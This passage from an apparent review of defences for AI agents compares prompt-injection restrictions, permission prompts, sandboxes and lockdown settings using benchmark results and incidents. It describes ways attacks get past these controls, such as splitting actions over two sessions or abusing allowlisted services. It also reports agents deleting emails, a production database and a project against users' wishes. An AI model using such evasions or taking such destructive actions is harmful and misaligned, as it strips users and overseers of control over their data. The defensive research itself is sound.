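Loose policies explain another 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon, but only 1.8% on AgentDojo. Often the policy specified the right folder or GitHub repository but not the exact file, so the attacker could change other files there. The remaining 16.1% on AgentDojo succeeded because Sapien often lets an agent read anything, since a task may require sources that nobody foresaw. One attacker's goal, for example, is just to have the agent visit a certain web address. Designers could restrict reading too, but agents would then fail some tasks that involve browsing.

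Agents completed almost as many tasks with these policies as without them. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than with no policy, and up to two fewer with the allowlist. On Toolathlon, their success rate with Sapien was within 4% of the rate without a policy. They also completed more Toolathlon tasks with Sapien than with the allowlist, because the model writing an allowlist often left out a risky tool that the task turned out to need.

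The task failures that Sapien caused usually came from wrong guesses about what the agent would find. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", which the user had typed, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of Sapien's refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, they made a permitted call after only 17 of 54 refusals, because most refusals blocked the only action that would complete the task.

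Sapien's larger drawback is delay. A Toolathlon task took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 seconds without a policy. AgentDojo tasks took 66–144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12–62 seconds without. Nearly all the extra time goes into writing the policy, since checking a call in code takes less than a millisecond. Two extra minutes hardly matter for a long background job, but a user who only wants to send an email will notice the wait.

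### Results from other systems

Muruaga also took the decision away from the model, but did so by having the test software insert the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate tool call. The restrictions then had to stop that call. They included bans on certain pairs of actions and a check of each action against the user's stated purpose.

Most other researchers plant text and let the model decide what to do. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway that checks tool calls on a separate computer, using a list of known payees for the banking tasks. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had a language model draft general rules from example tasks and attacks, and used a solver to search the rules for gaps. It also used AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents often have to get instructions or recipients from outside content.

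The table shows these results alongside those for NOMOS, FORGE, CaMeL and the gate from *The Same Zero*. The tests use AgentDojo unless the first column gives another benchmark. Each arrow points from the result without the restriction to the result with it.

| Restriction and test | Model | Attack and scoring | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien | Four Gemini and Claude models | Assumed hijack; any permitted route counts | 100% → 4.8–6.8% | 1–5 fewer of 97 |
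| Tool allowlist | Same four models | Same | 100% → 13.2–17.3% | 0–2 fewer of 97 |
| Sapien, Toolathlon | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Same | 100% → 35.4% | Within 4% |
| Tool allowlist, Toolathlon | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Same | 100% → 67.6% | Fewer than with Sapien |
| Banned action pairs and purpose check | Claude Haiku 4.5 for attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for tasks | Inserted call; benchmark's check | Theft of data or money: 75–100% → 0% | 8.6 or 13.9 points lower |
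| Gate and argument limits, banking | DeepSeek-chat | Four planted texts; benchmark's check | 4.3% → 0.5% | 86.6% → 79.7% |
| Tool filter, banking | DeepSeek-chat | Same | 4.3% → 0% | 86.6% → 25.0% |
| aiAuthZ, banking | Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash | 20 planted attacks per model; benchmark's check | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% |
| NOMOS, banking | Gemma 4 26B | Planted text; benchmark's check | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
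| NOMOS, Slack | Gemma 4 26B | Same | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| ActGov | Four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro | Planted text; benchmark's check | 3.1–6.9% → 0% | 65–88% → 61–76% |
| ActGov, AgentDyn | Same four models | Same | 3.6–11.1% → 0.4–0.7% | 47–77% → 43–67% |
| FORGE | GPT-4o | Planted text; benchmark's check | 25.2% → 1.7% | 79.0% → 57.3% |
| CaMeL | Main published set-up | Published results | Zero for some models | 84% → 77% |

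The CaMeL figures come from its developers, as cited by Yu and colleagues. Across the six set-ups in CaMeL's main evaluation, the share of completed tasks fell by 3 to 32 percentage points. Muruaga's smaller loss of 8.6 points applies when a person is available to approve important actions, and the larger loss applies when nobody is.

In Muruaga's test, 18 of 609 inserted attacks succeeded despite the restrictions. Twelve of them created a false calendar event in tasks where the user had also asked the agent to write something, so the attack looked like part of the job. Four deleted files because the restrictions didn't ban reading followed by deleting. A list of banned action pairs has to be complete. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded once Muruaga removed a single pair.

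### Why the rows can't be ranked

With no restriction, the success rate of the banking attacks ranges from zero to 46.5%, depending on the model and the planted text. NOMOS therefore had far more room to improve security than aiAuthZ. In Yin's test, 19 of the 25 attacks that succeeded against the undefended DeepSeek model used a text that simply stated the attacker's instruction, while a text that told the model to ignore its previous instructions never worked.

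The same restriction can give very different results. AgentDojo's tool filter has a model choose the tools for a task before the agent starts. During attacks, agents with this filter completed 25% of their tasks in Yin's banking test with DeepSeek, 49.7% in Yu and colleagues' banking test with Gemma, and 63.5% in Palumbo and colleagues' test with GPT-4o across all four AgentDojo settings. The filter stopped every attack in Yin's test but not in the other two. Because the results vary this much, Yin's 25% is weak evidence about tool allowlists in general.

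CaMeL's results vary even more. When Zhang and colleagues ran it with four other models, it completed 18–31% of AgentDojo's tasks and none of AgentDyn's. They had adapted CaMeL to fit their tests, which may explain part of the difference. No attacks succeeded against it on AgentDyn, but an agent that took no actions would also complete no tasks and let no attacks succeed.

AgentDojo's scoring sometimes counts blocked attacks as successes and sometimes misses attacks that succeeded. When Yu and colleagues ran NOMOS with the Llama 3.3 70B model, AgentDojo counted 11 Slack attacks as successes because the agent had proposed the attacker's calls, even though NOMOS had blocked them all. Palumbo and colleagues found the same problem with FORGE, whose attack success rate fell from 1.7% to 0.8% when they stopped counting attacks in which it had blocked all the attacker's calls. In Yin's banking test,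 a later audit found 11 attacks that AgentDojo's checks had missed.

An attack can also do harm without reaching its exact goal. In 8 of the 288 banking attacks on NOMOS with Gemma, the injection led the agent to pay someone already in the transaction history. NOMOS allowed these payments because the payees were already known, and AgentDojo did not count the attacks as successful because the attacker received nothing. With Llama, such payments totalled $41,250.

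Yin and Muruaga measured completed tasks in runs that contained an attack, while most of the others used runs without one. An injection can distract an agent from its work, so a restriction that blocks the injection may help the agent finish. With NOMOS, the Gemma agent completed fewer banking tasks in ordinary runs but slightly more during attacks, 67.4% compared with 64.9% without it.

### Which tasks do restrictions break?

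Restrictions block little useful work when the user names the person or account the agent should act on, but far more when the agent has to find it by reading. NOMOS mostly blocks writes to any person, channel, address or file the user has not named, except payees in the bank's records. This lowered the task completion rate by 5 percentage points for travel, 8.3 for banking, 22.5 for the office setting and 76.2 for Slack. The travel and banking losses could be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that.

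Yin had the same difficulty with travel bookings. After Yin extended the gate's rules to cover more tools and address fields, the gate blocked 29 calls in one test. One was an attack, and the other 28 were legitimate emails to the user's wife, which the rules required the gate to block because her address was not on its list.

More precise rules can recover some of this work. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies in FORGE. One used the data labels from FIDES and forbade consequential actions once untrusted content had entered the agent's context. The other checked where the arguments of each action came from, and could allow an action even if the agent had read something untrusted. Agents completed 32.2% of ordinary tasks under the first policy and 57.3% under the second, compared with 79.0% without a policy. Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate under both policies.

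Rules that suit one set of tasks can also fail on another. Zhang and colleagues wrote ActGov's rules using half of each benchmark's attack pairs and tested them on the other half, so the test resembled what they had already seen. When they used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, the agent completed only 10% of the tasks, compared with 60% under rules made for AgentDyn. Using the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo cut completed tasks from 75.5% to 22.4%. No attack succeeded in either case, since ActGov tends to refuse whatever its rules do not cover. A company that adds tools every month would have to keep revising such rules or accept that its agents will often fail.

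### Can limits make an agent work better?

Some restrictions help agents even when nobody is attacking them. Agents took 19.9% fewer turns with Sapien on the Toolathlon tasks that they completed both with and without it. Sapien shows the agent the policy before work begins, which Tiffany and colleagues think guides it through the steps. The test can't separate the effect of showing the policy from the effect of enforcing it, so a good plan might have helped as much without enforcement. The tasks still took longer overall because Sapien needed time to write the policies. On AgentDojo's short tasks, Sapien did not reduce the number of turns.

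Stronger evidence comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents that must follow a company's written rules, such as those on refunds and cancellations. Palumbo and colleagues tested three leading models on it, with and without FORGE enforcing the rules. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The gain came mostly from airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one action. Success on those tasks was 31.1 percentage points higher than on the same tasks without FORGE. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE.

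Weaker models may gain more. Yu and colleagues found that NOMOS raised Llama 3.3 70B's success on the airline tasks from 22.8% to 46.8%. The benchmark checks the final state of the company's records, so preventing one forbidden change can turn a failure into a success. The agent also learns from the refusal that it has made a mistake while it can still do something else. A company with clear written rules may therefore get more useful work from a restricted agent, even if nobody attacks it.

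### Free code and fixed-format tool calls

An agent that can run any code can do things nobody has built a tool for, so limiting it to fixed-format tool calls should make some tasks harder. None of these studies measured how much harder, because none gave the same agent the same tasks with and without that limit.

In the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues removed the tool for running Python from every agent, including those without a policy, which affected a handful of tasks. They also required Sapien to limit which terminal commands an agent could run, for example by allowing only "grep", which searches text. AgentDojo has no general-purpose tools of this kind. Sapien's small losses are therefore measured against agents that already had mostly narrow tools.

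CaMeL's planner writes a program, but in a restricted language and under many other rules, so its scores don't show how fixed formats compare with free code. A fair test would use the same model and tasks for both, and run the free code in a sandbox so that researchers could also compare the damage a hijacked agent does. Programming agents would probably lose the most from fixed formats, because much of their work consists of running code that did not exist when the task began. Issuing a refund, by contrast, requires only a payment tool with two arguments.

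### Do restrictions still pay when models resist injection?

A restriction prevents harm only when the model fails, but it can block legitimate work even when the model is behaving correctly. As models fail less often, the restriction prevents less harm and still blocks as much useful work. In Kodathala's banking test, none of the 20 attacks succeeded against either model without a defence, while the list of known payees blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Kodathala acknowledges that for Fable 5 the gateway did more harm than good on these tasks.

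That test was very small. A single blocked payment lowered completed tasks from 100% to 80%, which suggests it had only five ordinary tasks. Zero successful attacks in 20 independent attempts is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 14%. An agent could also resist an attack without completing its task. Fable 5 completed none of its tasks during the attacks, with or without the gateway.

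Other evidence also suggests that leading models have become hard to attack. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two published methods for training an attacker model found no successful injections against frontier models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security.

Other tests are less reassuring. Muruaga cites a Gray Swan competition in which people made 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Gray Swan has kept running the competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five rounds in 2026 up to August. Muruaga also cites the TRAP benchmark, in which attacks succeeded 13–43% of the time across six frontier models. *INFUSE* (2026), published in October, found an average success rate of 19.6%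 across its models. It warns against reading much into Claude Sonnet 4.6's low rate of 3.2%, because a spending limit cut that model's runs short.

A model that is safe in one setting may be vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts gave an attacker a 78.6% chance of success. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. Some situations must have been much harder to attack than others, because if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 20 attempts would have given an attacker a 98% chance of success.

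Kodathala's own results outside banking also favour restrictions. In eight scenarios based on real incidents with agents, Fable 5 refused every attack, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused only half, and two other models refused 38%. Kodathala used a strict standard, counting a failure if the model made the dangerous call in any of five tries. With the gateway, none of the dangerous calls could run. This is expected, because the policy reserves those tools for the agent's owner and the attacker is someone else.

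Attackers can also adapt, whereas most AgentDojo tests use fixed attack texts. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that learns to attack by competing against defending models. According to *Climbing the Hill*, this is one method that reportedly works against frontier models. Once attackers have tools like this, a low attack success rate measured with older texts may not last long.

Some restrictions withstand attackers who adapt better than others do. Yin's attacker rewrote each failed attempt over seven rounds, and its success rate rose from 20% to 83% against a word filter and from 7% to 30% against argument limits alone. The gate that required a recorded confirmation stopped every attempt, although the model complied with the attacker 83% of the time. Muruaga tried 24 attacks that used full knowledge of the restrictions, and one succeeded by spreading its actions over two sessions.

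The amount of resistance needed depends on how much harm a successful attack does. Suppose that one task in 1,000 contains an injection and the model follows 1% of injections, so an attack succeeds in one task in 100,000. A policy like Sapien's might lose 3% of legitimate tasks and block 94% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. It would be worth using only if a successful attack did as much harm as about 3,200 failed tasks. If each failed task wastes five minutes, that is roughly 270 hours of lost work. The theft of a customer database could easily do more harm than that, but a false calendar entry would not. If the model followed 10% of injections, the threshold would drop to about 27 hours.

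The calculation is less favourable to a strict list that loses 20% of tasks, which would be worthwhile only if attacks were more than six times as harmful. The calculation also leaves out the agent's own mistakes, which better resistance to injection does not prevent. Sapien can stop some of these mistakes, and FORGE's airline results show that they can be common enough for a restriction to do more good than harm on ordinary work. As models get better at ignoring injections, preventing such mistakes will become a bigger part of the case for restricting them, and the best restrictions will let the agent try again.

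## What happens to agent restrictions in everyday use?

Researchers testing a restriction keep it in place throughout, but when a product has one, many users approve exceptions, turn an exception into a standing rule or switch the restriction off.

### How agents ask for permission

In October 2025, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing one or running most commands, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the default settings of six programming agents. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before writing to the user's project, while Codex, Cursor and OpenCode did not. Devin, another programming agent, asks the user to approve a whole plan and later the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*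 (2026).

Many approval prompts also include an option to remember the answer. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex showed a short script and offered the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i" (sed -i is a command for editing files). A user who picks this option approves both the harmless edit and later edits made with that command.

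Isolation can also lead to permission prompts. Codex and Cursor run commands in a sandbox by default, but if a command fails there, they can ask the user to let it run outside. The user then decides whether the sandbox's limits apply to that command.

### How carefully do people answer?

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so someone who read every one would also approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

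Better evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment comparing its classifier with people. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers programming work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own files at stake, so developers may be more careful in their own work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it wanted to replace the prompts with its classifier. But low stakes don't explain why refusals became rarer as sessions went on, because the stakes didn't change. Security researchers call this decline in attention "approval fatigue". Refusals could also have become rarer partly because the testers who got through 50 prompts were hastier from the start.

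Developers describe the same habit in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful checking defeated the purpose of using an agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

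Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who reads only the finished code can miss a command that deleted a file or sent a password somewhere, because neither action necessarily leaves a trace in the code.

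Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard of and how many actions they approved. Both surveys relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how common it is to approve actions without close review.

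Even an attentive user may not be able to judge whether a request is safe, because the prompt usually shows the text of a command, which may reveal little about its effects. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, the command looked like a routine set-up step, but approving it let any code hidden in the set-up file run.

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the classifier by default instead of asking the user about each action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking.

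### Do people write good rules for themselves?

A standing rule spares users from approving the same action repeatedly, but they can easily make it too broad. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

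These users had a practical reason to choose broad rules. A developer who approves one Python program will probably have to approve another soon after, and a rule that covers only the first doesn't prevent another approval prompt.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people outside the software industry could protect themselves with simpler rules. The study had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the agent's assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

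Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
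|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, or the participant if the model was unsure | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the least protection, mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Participants had individually approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

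The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A checker that flags every doubtful action therefore gives limited protection if a person makes the final decision.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted an action as overreach if the tasks did not require it, but a traveller might be glad of $12 travel insurance or a call to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved. People who had written rules approved more of the same actions than people who had not, which is harder to explain. The difference from the first group was statistically reliable, but the difference from the second was not once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People who had written rules may have felt that the rules already protected them, although Yan did not test this.

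### Isolation instead of questions

An agent that can do little damage needs the user's approval less often. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that lets the agent read files and write inside the user's workspace but blocks the network by default. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Both limits matter, because an agent that could write anywhere might escape the sandbox and reach the network.

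Isolation also works when the user has been fooled. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to give Claude Code ordinary-looking instructions that included sending login credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that checks whether the user asked for an action is little help here, because the user did ask. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the connection would have prevented the leak.

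Anthropic uses stricter isolation in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because it doesn't expect the average user to understand shell commands. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has shared. Users can let Cowork read and change the files in a shared folder but not delete them, though Cowork can still overwrite their contents.

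Sandboxes cause trouble when legitimate work needs something outside them. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which agents misused files or were able to do so. In 41 of them, the sandbox did not suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked tests or access to a graphics processor, and repeated offers to run commands outside the sandbox pushed users to turn it off completely.

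Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that asks the user fewer questions by making an agent's mistakes reversible. It holds the agent's changes to files in a separate area until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command changed. It still asks before letting the agent read sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as it did without YoloFS, about 99% of the time, with less input from the user. YoloFS covers only files on the user's computer, so it can't restore an email or a database that the agent has deleted from an online service.

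### Turning functions off

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that removes risky functions instead of asking the user about them. Lockdown Mode is meant to stop a prompt injection from sending a user's data to an attacker. It turns off or limits live web access, images in responses, file downloads, live connections to other services, Agent Mode (in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online) and Deep Research (which compiles reports from many sources). ChatGPT can still look at stored copies of web pages, because this sends no live request outside OpenAI's network.

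OpenAI designed the mode for a small number of people who face advanced attacks, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it. The company introduced the mode in February 2026 for organisations, including schools and healthcare providers, and extended it to personal accounts in June.

A user who turns on Lockdown Mode makes one decision before starting work instead of dozens during it. An attacker who gets text into a stored web page may still distort ChatGPT's answer, but has far fewer ways to get data out. The drawback is that a user who needs current information from the web has to turn the mode off or go without that information.

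Organisations can loosen the mode's restrictions by choosing which apps, and which actions within them, remain available. Each app or action they keep makes the mode more useful but may also create another way for data to leak. For people who don't use the mode, OpenAI labels certain functions, such as internet access for Codex, "Elevated Risk" and lets users decide whether to use them.

### Lost emails, a lost database and a lost project

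In February 2026, Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent began deleting emails even though Yue had told it to seek approval first. The instruction had disappeared from the agent's working memory, and nothing outside the model enforced it. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports of instructions disappearing this way and another 38 of agents ignoring instructions that were still in memory.

An enforced confirmation would almost certainly have saved Yue's emails, since Yue was telling the agent to stop while it worked and was unlikely to have approved the deletions. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a personal assistant with such a rule. The model can read some of Lambert's records freely, but the server holds any request to create, change or delete a record until Lambert approves it in an app. The server assumes a tool can change things unless the tool's description says otherwise.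 Each approval lasts at most ten minutes and covers only the exact request Lambert saw.

In April a company founder said that a Cursor agent running a Claude Opus model had deleted the database its live service depended on, along with all the backups. Lambert, citing a report by Live Science, writes that the agent did this with a single call to a cloud provider. Any limits in place did not stop the call.

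Lambert argues that an enforced confirmation would have prevented this loss too, but that is less certain. Lambert's assistant can change records only through tools that Lambert's server provides, so the server can identify which requests to hold for confirmation. A programming agent with a shell can contact a cloud provider through a general-purpose command, and its user might see only a line of code that looks like many others. After 50 confirmation prompts, most people would probably approve it. It would have been more dependable to give the agent a credential that could not delete databases and to keep a backup that the credential could not reach.

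In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, a Cursor user turned off file-deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Leaving the protection on might have saved the project, although other users reported agents that used a shell command when they could not delete a file with the built-in tool.

Such losses are often permanent. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. This figure is weak evidence of how often agents destroy data, since people are more likely to report a disaster than a file they restored in a minute.

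### Why approved lists permit more than they seem to

People usually add a tool or web address to an allowlist for one purpose, but doing so also permits everything else that can be done through it. Cowork's allowlist of internet addresses had to include Anthropic's service because the product can't run without it. Someone outside the company showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude send the user's files to another person's account on that service. Anthropic now blocks traffic that doesn't belong to the user's own session, and recommends treating each allowed address as permission to use every function reachable through it.

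Permitted actions can also do harm in combination, as harmless words did in children's chat. An agent allowed to edit a project's files and run its tests can write code into a test and run it, so the two permissions together let it run almost anything. Zhong and colleagues also found reports of agents that were allowed to edit a project and used that permission to change the security settings of the program they were working in.

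Lists of commands are also weak because the same command can be safe or destructive depending on its arguments. Some of the six programming agents have more than 100 built-in rules for sorting commands, but most of these rules check the text of a command, not what it will do. Security advisories record flaws in such allowlists, and 11 of the 290 reports came from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws.

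A product can also act before its restrictions take effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code loaded a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

Users may respond to a stricter list of allowed actions by turning it off. Zhong and colleagues counted 80 reports in which the user had set the agent to run without asking for permission. A list that users keep on may therefore protect them better than a stricter one they turn off.

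### Official advice

Governments have begun to publish advice specifically on AI agents. Anthropic refers readers to guidance on adopting them from six agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre and including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA. It also points to a project at the US standards agency NIST on how agents should identify themselves and what they should be authorised to do.

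NIST's general catalogue of security controls already applies least privilege to programs that act on a user's behalf. For example, an agent that fixes a website should not have credentials for the company's backups.

Anthropic advises companies to decide how strictly to isolate an agent based on how well the user can judge what it is about to do. A developer can reasonably decide on some exceptions, but for people who can't read shell commands, Anthropic recommends a fixed boundary set by an administrator. Even with auto mode on, it tells users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems that a business depends on.
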